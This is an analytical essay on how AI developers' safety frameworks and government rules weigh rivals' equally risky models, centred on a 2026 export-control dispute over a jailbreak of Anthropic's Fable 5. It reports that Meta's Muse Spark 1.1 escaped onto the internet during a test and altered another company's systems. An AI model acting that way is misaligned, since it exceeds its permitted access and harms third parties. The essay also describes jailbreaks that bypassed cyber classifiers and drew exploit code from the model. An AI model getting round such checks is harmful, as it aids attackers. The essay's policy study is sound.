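Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, did not mention competitors' models. In the second, in February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower version for security. The framework now allows less security than it recommends if a model's abilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This is easier to defend than a general permission to weaken safeguards, because securing one model does little if a thief can steal another with the same abilities. But the company would need to know a lot about a rival's security to judge whether the rival's model is easier to steal.

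Meta makes the comparison earlier, when it assesses a model's risk. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. If two companies' models could each guide an attacker through making the same nerve agent, neither would be unique, because the attacker could use the other. Withholding both might still prevent the attack. Meta's test could therefore find no critical model even when several models could enable the catastrophe. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, and Meta may apply it less literally.

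Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, and explicitly counts open-weight models among them. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Amazon may not have meant to include rivals' models, but a rival's chatbot is an existing tool. Neither company explains what would happen if a rival's model were equally dangerous.

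### Official rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it promise to protect the weights of their most advanced models against theft. But a model is exempt if it is less capable, not just equally capable, than at least one model that anyone can download. This is one of the most reasonable uses of the equal-risk argument, because few thieves would bother to steal something worse than what they can get for free. The exemption may be hard to apply if a model is worse than the downloadable one at most things but better at something dangerous, such as designing viruses.

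The exemption covers only security, so a developer cannot use it to drop a filter on what its model tells users. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the EU's rules allow developers to compare themselves with competitors when deciding on such safeguards.

The Code lets a developer do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and METR (2025) included this option in a sample framework that draws on the Code. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable, so showing that its own model resembles a dangerous one would not reduce the testing required.

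In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tied an export control to the power of the best open-weight model. The rule required licences to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations to many countries. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Meta's largest open-weight model at the time had used only about 4 × 10^25 calculations, so the exemption for closed models had little immediate effect. If someone had later published the weights of a much more powerful model, every closed model less powerful than that one would have become exempt.

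The exemption had a clear advantage over the older procedure for foreign availability, which required exporters to show that foreign suppliers could provide enough of the product. Supply is not in doubt for an open-weight model, because anyone can copy it as often as they like. But the baseline could only rise, because nobody can recall weights after publication. A single developer, perhaps in a country that the rule was aimed at, could also have ended the control on many American models by publishing the weights of a better one. The exemption was never tested, because the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The department cited the burden on companies and the damage to relations with other countries, not the link to open-weight models.

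California's SB 1047, a bill the state legislature passed in 2024, used a different baseline. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms, but it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than the models the bill covered. A developer could therefore have cited a textbook or website that contained the same information, but not another company's equally large model. The exclusion would have been fairly simple to apply because it did not depend on how easily users could switch models.

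Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. He wrote that regulating only the large ones could give people a false sense of security. That argument supports a broader bill as much as it supports a veto. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It too excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't rely on this exclusion just because a rival's model, large or small, provides the same information.

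| Policy or rule | What it compares the model with | When the comparison matters | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless developer | Global catastrophe is imminent | May loosen restrictions, in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | Another leading developer | It passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower safeguards |
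| Anthropic, since 2026 | Its competitors | Clear evidence that Anthropic leads, or strong evidence that all competitors are careful | Must contain the risk or match them, and delay if necessary |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another leading developer | OpenAI confirms that a dangerous model lacks comparable safeguards | May lower safeguards, but not to the rival's level |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | Abilities are not meaningfully different | May reduce security |
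| Meta, February 2025 | The world without this model | The catastrophe could happen anyway | Model does not reach the critical threshold |
| EU Code, security | Any downloadable model | The developer's model is less capable | No duty under the Code to secure the weights |
| AI Diffusion Rule, withdrawn | The best open-weight model | The closed model is less powerful | No licence needed for the weights |
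| SB 1047, vetoed | Public sources other than the covered models | An ordinary person could get the information there | Harm does not count |

### How small adjustments could add up

Most of these developers belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* contrasts fixed historical baselines with ones that move as other models appear. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline lets developers respond to events, but it may allow "risk creep". The Forum did not settle which baseline to use, but suggested that developers might benefit from a common approach.

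Chen and Alaga, who distinguished pre-AI from post-AI baselines in 2025, worried about the same upward drift, which is faster when several developers take small steps at once. Suppose six developers each consider a 3% increase in total risk too small to matter, and each makes two such changes a year. Together, the twelve changes would raise total risk by about 43% in a year. A fixed baseline would reveal the rise, but only if someone measured the total.

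Williams and colleagues compare this gradual increase to a frog in slowly heating water. They distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one developer abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid losing customers. The least careful developer then effectively sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would stop it from starting a race or undercutting the company that did. But if the least careful developer weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could lower its own again too, provided it still met the other conditions.

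Different policies could also interact. In a hypothetical case, a developer with a test like Meta's publishes a model because something similar is already available and the new one is not uniquely dangerous. OpenAI might then cite that model as a reason to lower its filters, and Google DeepMind might cite it as a reason to spend less on security. All three would be following their own policies, so reviewing one company's decision at a time might not be enough.

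Other industries tend to use a better comparison. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This also compares a system with others, but with good practice rather than the least careful competitor. The closest parallel they found to the AI clauses was in research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories operate under strict official supervision.

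Developers may also get the comparison wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it could not tell whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. A rival's closed model is even harder to assess, because a developer may not know, for example, what the rival removed from the training data or how closely it monitors its users. Competitive pressure also gives the developer a reason to underrate the rival's safety efforts. Open-weight models are easier to assess because anyone can test them with the safeguards off, so OpenAI could probably meet its standard of proof most easily when the rival's model is open-weight.

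### The reply that restraint leaves the careless in front

Anthropic's defence is that holding back alone could make things worse. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do useful safety research on the best models or influence how governments regulate them. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem because everyone might be better off if all developers slowed down, but no developer gains by slowing down alone. It acknowledged in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

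Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, gave another reason: the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company that is free to continue may be more honest about the danger. Williams and Freund accept much of this. They were rather negative about the new policy at first, but came to prefer an open admission to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the pause and its old exception, it would have had an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't.

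Williams and Freund also think Anthropic gave up a way to warn governments. A pause by a leading developer would have been a credible warning because it was costly, and it might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable is much easier to ignore when the company carries on anyway. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports. And if the problem really is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should be doing more to get binding rules for everyone. Karnofsky thought sufficient regulation did not look likely.

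A weakness of the defence is that any developer can use it. If three leading companies each believe they are more careful than the other two, each has a reason to keep going, and all three may continue even though each would rather they all stopped. At least two of them must be wrong about being the most careful. A careful company that stays in front may also pressure competitors to hurry, which would cancel some of the benefit of its influence.

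The argument is also much stronger for some safeguards than for others. A developer that went a year without new models could lose its place among the leaders and the safety research that depends on that position, but a filter that blocks a few chemistry questions is unlikely to have that effect. Anthropic's policy largely reflects this difference, since its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons do not depend on rivals' actions, while its promises to delay mostly depend on them.

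Short delays seem possible even without an agreement. OpenAI slowed some of its training in August 2026 without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, for reasons it said were unrelated to any safety incident. These examples weaken the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible, but they are too brief to show what would happen to a developer that stopped for a year.

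Anthropic and OpenAI would both prefer rules that apply to all developers. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must show that their models are safe and whether their evidence is good enough. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards before their models exceeded agreed capability limits. Under such standards, a careful company would no longer be at a disadvantage. Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce the limits.

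They would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between developers and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because those figures come from its internal code. A common standard would remove much of the reason to watch rivals, but somebody would still have to measure rivals' models on the same scale.

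## What happened when the argument was made against the US order on Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026 the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's newest models three days after their launch. The company replied to the order with the equal-risk argument, saying that other models could already do what had alarmed the officials.

### One model in two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on its answers. An older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that some flagged requests would be harmless.

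Anthropic argued only that Fable with its classifiers on was as safe as its rivals, and never made that claim for the underlying model. At the launch, it wrote that models of this class could help malicious people cause serious harm in ways that other sources could not. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded that Fable gave no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers caught nearly all such work in its tests.

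Those tests did not involve attempts to evade the classifiers. Anthropic reported that outside hackers had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to do so without finding a universal jailbreak, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Fable's main rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had done worse. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the result.

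### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on the evening of Friday 12 June not to give any foreign national, even one inside the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence.

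The government did not publish the order, but Bloomberg saw a copy. Bloomberg's account, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), describes threats of criminal and civil penalties but no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* called the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Even the members of Congress who questioned the Commerce Department six days later were relying on public accounts, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

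Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, which may have been the aim. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi cites a Wall Street Journal report in which officials confirmed that they had meant to force a complete withdrawal.

### What each side said

In its statement that night, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company said the flaws shown in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It named GPT-5.5 as one model with the same level of ability.

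Anthropic also warned that if the government made every developer withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. This argument depends on rivals' safeguards rather than their models' abilities. It would hold even if Fable were far more capable than GPT-5.5, provided that, as Anthropic suspected, nobody could build a model that resists every jailbreak. But it is weaker as a defence of Fable in particular, because a narrow jailbreak matters more in a more dangerous model.

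Officials said the company had declined to fix a serious bypass. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public account in a social media post, reported in The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he wrote. Sacks found it hard to see how a company that had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon could now call a jailbreak of it minor. Anthropic called the dispute a misunderstanding.

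Officials also complained anonymously that Anthropic had not waited for the government's new process for reviewing models, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. This complaint was weak because President Trump had signed the order creating the process only a week before the launch. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) explains that the order also made participation voluntary, gave agencies 60 days to decide which models it covered, and ruled out using it to require permission for releases.

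Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advises the Commerce Department, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used known flaws and ones they had planted, and that turning Fable's answers into test scripts took several manual steps. She considered this ordinary defensive work. More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that the order took tools from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

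Moussouris went further and wrote that restricting the models would do "nothing to impede attackers". That would be true only if almost all attackers would switch to equally good substitutes. Such substitutes existed for the work in the Amazon report, but not yet for everything Mythos 5 could do.

### What the comparison with other models found

Anthropic published its comparison on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could all identify the flaws that Fable had identified in the Amazon report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the older GPT-5.4 and the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

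Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the work in the report. If an attacker could get the same help from Haiku, getting it from Fable added very little risk. Anthropic had a great deal at stake, but Moussouris's reading of the report supports the comparison, and neither Sacks's post nor Lutnick's letter included a competing test.

The task was too easy to reveal differences between the models, so the result is poor evidence about the model as a whole. The system card includes harder tests, which Anthropic ran with Mythos 5's safeguards switched off.

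| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Share of steps completed towards exploiting flaws in part of Chrome | 78% | 40% |
| Working exploits for flaws in part of Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |

GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws but much worse at turning flaws into attacks. It scored 34% on the Chrome test, less than half of Mythos 5's score. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so its percentages overstate how often the attacks would work against a real user, but the gap between the models is still large. The Amazon demonstration mostly involved finding flaws, where one would expect Fable to perform much like its rivals.

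The important question was therefore whether the same bypass could also reach the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Thezvi, who thought the order absurd, illustrated the officials' best argument with a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. The bear did no harm, but it was out of the cage. Likewise, the fact that other models could produce the same harmless results doesn't show what else the bypass could have reached.

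If the Amazon researchers tried only easy tasks, Anthropic's comparison would have produced the same result whether the bypass was shallow or deep. Thezvi proposed a better test, in which people would attack real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos could exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. The attackers would not know where the flaw was. Some would use Fable with the bypass, and others would use the weaker models. If the bypass was serious, the Fable group should do clearly better.

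Anthropic's account describes no such experiment, but the company concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, which is plausible. As a margin for error, the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it judged that the bypass had only let through requests in this margin. A request to build a complete attack looks quite different from the defensive work in the report, so a method that works for one may well fail for the other. This reasoning depends on how the classifiers work, and the fact that Haiku and GPT-5.5 can do the easy task does not support it.

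Sacks made the opposite mistake by treating a jailbreak of Fable as if it necessarily unlocked the whole cyberweapon, which the public evidence did not show either. Neither side had published a test of how much the bypass unlocked, so a brief suspension to find out might have been reasonable. Thezvi accepted that the government should be able to take such a model offline and should get some deference in an emergency. Keeping the model off the market for more than two weeks is much harder to justify if a few days of testing could have settled the question.

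Anthropic's comparison would also have been a poor fit for the export rules on foreign availability, because its best-known example, GPT-5.5, is American. The TikTok ruling suggests that the government may sometimes restrict one product without restricting similar ones, but in that case it had to defend its reasons in court.

### Partial access, and then a new classifier

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Fable stayed restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms or the list at any time.

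The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if the government was worried mainly about who could use the model, since it could vet 100 organisations but not the general public. Limiting access and filtering requests can partly replace each other.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. In its announcement, Anthropic says the classifier does so in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

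The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Even a small error rate can block many honest requests, because honest programmers vastly outnumber attackers. As a hypothetical example, if 100 out of a million coding requests were malicious uses of the technique, a classifier that stopped 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would block 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 honest ones. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to block this behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic's announcement partly supports her warning.

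The new classifier left most uses of Fable intact, so Anthropic could accept it and still oppose the withdrawal. But by Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. For the work in the Amazon report, the classifier passes the user to Opus 4.8, which can also do the job, so displacement is nearly complete and automatic. The classifier can prevent much harm only if the technique would also have worked for something Opus 4.8 cannot do, and Anthropic denied that it would. The classifier may still be worth having in case Anthropic was wrong.

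It is unclear how much the equal-risk argument contributed to the lifting of the controls. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited "significant progress" in talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. He did not publicly accept the argument that the order was a mistake because other models were equally capable. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards and promised it earlier access to future models, so the outcome was a negotiated settlement rather than a win for the equal-risk argument.

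### A scale for judging jailbreaks

The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it.

The first criterion builds the equal-risk argument into the scale, because a jailbreak scores low if weaker or rival models can already do what it unlocks. That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. But testers would need to measure the most that a jailbreak can unlock, not just what its discoverer tried. Otherwise the scale would have the same weakness as the Fable comparison. A jailbreak's score would also fall as rival models improved.

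Rivals improved quickly. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July for the model's worldwide launch. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* quotes OpenAI's score of 73.5% for the new model on the Chrome test, close to Mythos 5's 78%. A claim that rivals matched the underlying model would have been clearly wrong on 12 June, but four weeks later it would have been nearly right on that test.

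The launch of GPT-5.6 also shows that releases did not stop across the industry, but it does not refute Anthropic's warning, because there is no sign that the government applied the same standard to OpenAI. Instead, the government reviewed GPT-5.6 before its wider release, a process that OpenAI said was not sustainable.

### Reviewing closed models and leaving out open-weight ones

Meanwhile, the government was designing the voluntary review that Trump had ordered on 2 June. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials were to use a classified testing process to set a threshold based on a model's cyber capabilities. A developer could then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

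On 4 August, officials showed the plan to leading AI companies at the White House. The officials had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), so its contents are known mainly through people who attended or heard about the meetings. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that the plan covers only closed models with the most advanced capabilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. The plan leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it should restrict them once they are released. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

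If these accounts are right, two models with the same ability to attack software get different treatment depending on whether the developer publishes the weights. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. The policy also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

The chip maker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association had campaigned for open-weight models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in the White House meetings. The campaigners had been fighting a different proposal, by some officials, to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. They argued that such models increase competition and let small companies adapt AI cheaply to their own needs. That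 is a good reason not to ban open-weight models, but a much weaker reason not to test them.

A more direct argument for the exclusion is that a review would achieve nothing, because users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the weights. A ban would stop law-abiding American companies and researchers but not malicious people abroad, who would still download the files.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, rejects this in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants the government to review them and restrict any that fail. He points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy doesn't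 think that is a reason to test it less.

He is less convincing when he argues that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. The two cases are not very similar, because the developer of a closed model decides who may fine-tune it and can withdraw that permission. His reply about enforcement is better. Most people get open-weight models from a few hosting sites or run them on rented computers, and many of the companies involved are subject to American law. As with other restricted products, the inconvenience would probably stop some people, though not determined attackers.

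Open weights cannot be recalled, which is also a reason to review a model before releasing them. If testers find a problem in a closed model a month after launch, the developer can add a classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable. An open-weight model can be held back only before it is published. The promise not to restrict open-weight models after release may be realistic, but it does not justify exempting them from a review before release.

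A voluntary American review might still attract few of the models that matter most, because a Chinese developer has little reason to give the US government early access. MacCarthy would require developers to comply before they could sell to American customers, which would also give the United States something to bargain with in safety talks with China. Z.AI's decision to hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks suggests that a Chinese developer may accept a short delay for safety, though perhaps not one controlled by the US government.

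The exclusion may not be permanent. Officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the review to open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). The White House completed the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

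Anthropic has since loosened the kind of safeguard in dispute. In September it released Fable 5.1, which it designed to block the same risky work as Fable 5 but allow some searching for software flaws. In June, the equal-risk argument had been strongest for finding flaws, because so many other models could already do it.

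## Does a rival's equal risk lessen a developer's responsibility or make a rule unfair?

In the dispute over Fable, Anthropic compared the model with its rivals to predict what withdrawing it would achieve. If other models could find the same software flaws, withdrawing Fable would prevent little harm. A developer may also use this comparison as an excuse, feeling that nobody can blame it for harm that would have happened anyway, or that a rule is unfair if it covers only one of several equally dangerous products. These are moral claims, and both could be wrong even if the prediction is right.

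### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Suppose a scientist gets an offer to develop chemical weapons. He thinks his country should not do this research, but he knows that if he refuses, someone just as capable will accept. He could defend accepting on the grounds that his refusal would make no difference. Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a paper from 1975, finds this defence surprisingly hard to refute. But it would also excuse almost anything, even contract killing, since someone else is always willing to do it.

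Glover doubts that it helps to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be terrible if every scientist developed chemical weapons. But this scientist's act can also be described as taking a job that an equally capable person would otherwise take, and if everyone did only that, there would be no more weapons than before. Ignoring what other people will actually do avoids this result, but it can be disastrous. For example, a country might disarm alone because it would be good if all countries disarmed.

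Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he accepts the defence when an act really changes nothing. He thinks this is rarer than people suppose, because they overlook side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work on principle may make it slightly less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He can also look for more useful research. If he takes the job planning to work slowly, he will have to deceive his employer for years, and the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life.

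Some side effects reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. A small party that loses votes looks less likely to win next time, so it loses more. A race to the bottom on AI safety would be another spiral. A leading AI developer also has much more influence than an unknown scientist, because other companies may copy its policies. But Glover admits that side effects cannot always defeat the excuse. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family to feed and can't find other work, taking the job may be better on balance.

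People also confuse making no difference with making a small one. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes only one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which still adds up to one lunch.

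An AI developer that raises total risk by an amount too small to measure is much like a bandit in the second raid. The excuse works better when there is a real threshold. If a candidate already has enough votes to win, one more changes nothing. If an attacker already has a model that can do everything he needs, a second identical one may add nothing to his chances.

### When each of two causes is enough

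Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act alone makes no one worse off. In one example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Parfit accepted that neither gunman alone made the victim worse off, since he would have died anyway, but thought it absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong, because together they harmed him.

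Without a limit, that explanation would include people who had nothing to do with the shooting, so Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Here that group is the two gunmen. If two developers publish models that would each be enough for the same attack, both belong to the group, and neither can use the other's release as an excuse.

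Another pair of Parfit's cases helps to separate a good excuse from a bad one. In both, someone tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and a second person then kills him painlessly. In one case, the second person would have killed him even without the poison, so both killers are responsible. In the other, the second person acts to save somebody else, knowing that this will unavoidably kill the man, and does so only because the man is already doomed. Parfit thought the second person acted rightly in this case and that the poisoner alone was to blame.

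This suggests asking what an AI developer would have done if the rival had not released its model. A company that was going to publish anyway, and then found that a competitor had published first, is like the killer who didn't need the poison. A company that had held its model back has a much better excuse if it publishes only because a rival's irreversible release has made holding back pointless and network defenders need the tool. This test is hard to apply because both companies would probably describe themselves in the second way.

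Four years later, in the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) decided that his appeal to the group had been a mistake. He still thought the gunmen acted wrongly together, but he now judged each gunman by what that gunman had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, each was attempting murder. If they had agreed to shoot, each was wrong to agree, because that made the other's shot more likely. In the hard case, they made no agreement but each was certain that the other would fire, and Parfit thought that blame would then depend on their motives.

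Companies rarely have that kind of certainty, and the draft also covers what to do without it. If holding back alone has no downside, one should do it when there is even a slight chance that enough others will too. Otherwise, one has to weigh the downside against that chance. Suppose that filters on two AI models would together stop 20 harms a year, but that one filter is useless without the other because attackers will simply use the unprotected model. If a filter's inconvenience to honest users is as bad as one harm a year, it is worth adopting when the chance that the rival will have one is above 5%. If the safeguard is instead a long delay that is as bad as 15 harms, the chance has to be above 75%. A careless rival is therefore a much better excuse for dropping a safeguard that imposes a large burden than for dropping one that imposes a small burden.

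The harm a developer could cause by being wrong also matters. In his earlier book, Parfit points out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not deserve much thought, but that a nuclear engineer should certainly think about the same chance of killing a million. A developer might be 99% sure that terrorists could get the same help from a rival. If that help could lead to 100,000 deaths, the 1% chance that the developer is wrong still amounts to 1,000 deaths on average.

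*Overdetermination and Obligation*, a book chapter on acts that make no difference by themselves, also rejects Parfit's original view. It holds that the wrongness of such acts depends on the intentions behind them, and that intentions affect whether a person owes compensation. Two developers that removed the same filter could then deserve different judgements if one thought the filter useless and the other wanted its rival's customers. This matches how many people judge individuals, but it is harder to apply to a company, where an engineer may have the first reason and the sales department the second.

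Several developers can use a rival's equal risk as an excuse at the same time, and their excuses may reinforce one another. If developers A and B each remove a filter because they expect the other to do so, both predictions come true. Each can then cite the other's behaviour as proof that its own made no difference, although both filters might have stayed in place if either developer had been less sure of what the other would do.

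### Risk that belongs to nobody

Some people think the idea of marginal risk is an excuse. One critic, writing on an internet forum, imagines a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its managers learn that another laboratory is equally careless, but this does not make their own carelessness acceptable. The critic also objects that the excuse discourages companies from cooperating, when they should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks.

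The laboratory example is persuasive, but it isn't really an argument against measuring marginal risk. A second independent laboratory nearly doubles the risk, as does a second AI model that might escape control. Its marginal risk is almost as large as its absolute risk, so it would be unacceptable by either measure, correctly calculated. The example is a good answer to the assumption that marginal risk must be tiny whenever a rival is equally dangerous.

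One reader replied with a case in which the third developer's marginal risk is small. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first such AI built determines the outcome, and it has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The critic accepted that dividing the total risk by the number of developers can exaggerate what each one adds.

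The three developers in this example are interchangeable, so each can say that it adds less than three points of risk. Their marginal risks sum to 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points that, by this measure, no developer caused. Dividing the total equally, at nearly 30 points each, is a more sensible way to share responsibility, though it doesn't show what would happen if only one of them stopped. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that all three could agree to stop, and that adding more developers might make such an agreement harder.

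Another reader objected that developers don't defend their work this way, and that they take part because they believe they improve the odds of a good outcome. That defense is closer to Anthropic's argument about collective action. It is also a bigger claim than saying a company makes no difference, because the company has to show that it makes things better.

### What a court might ask

A company accused of negligence might reply that its safeguards were as good as everyone else's. American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. In the classic case, two tugs left Norfolk, Virginia, in March 1928, each towing three coal barges, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a proper radio receiver, so their captains missed an evening forecast that would have led them to take shelter. Tug owners commonly left it to their crews to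 bring a radio.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that the tugs were unfit for the voyage. Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged". He also counted against the tugs the decision of four rival captains to take shelter that day, which he treated as the opinion of impartial experts. At least some of those captains had taken shelter after getting an earlier and milder forecast.

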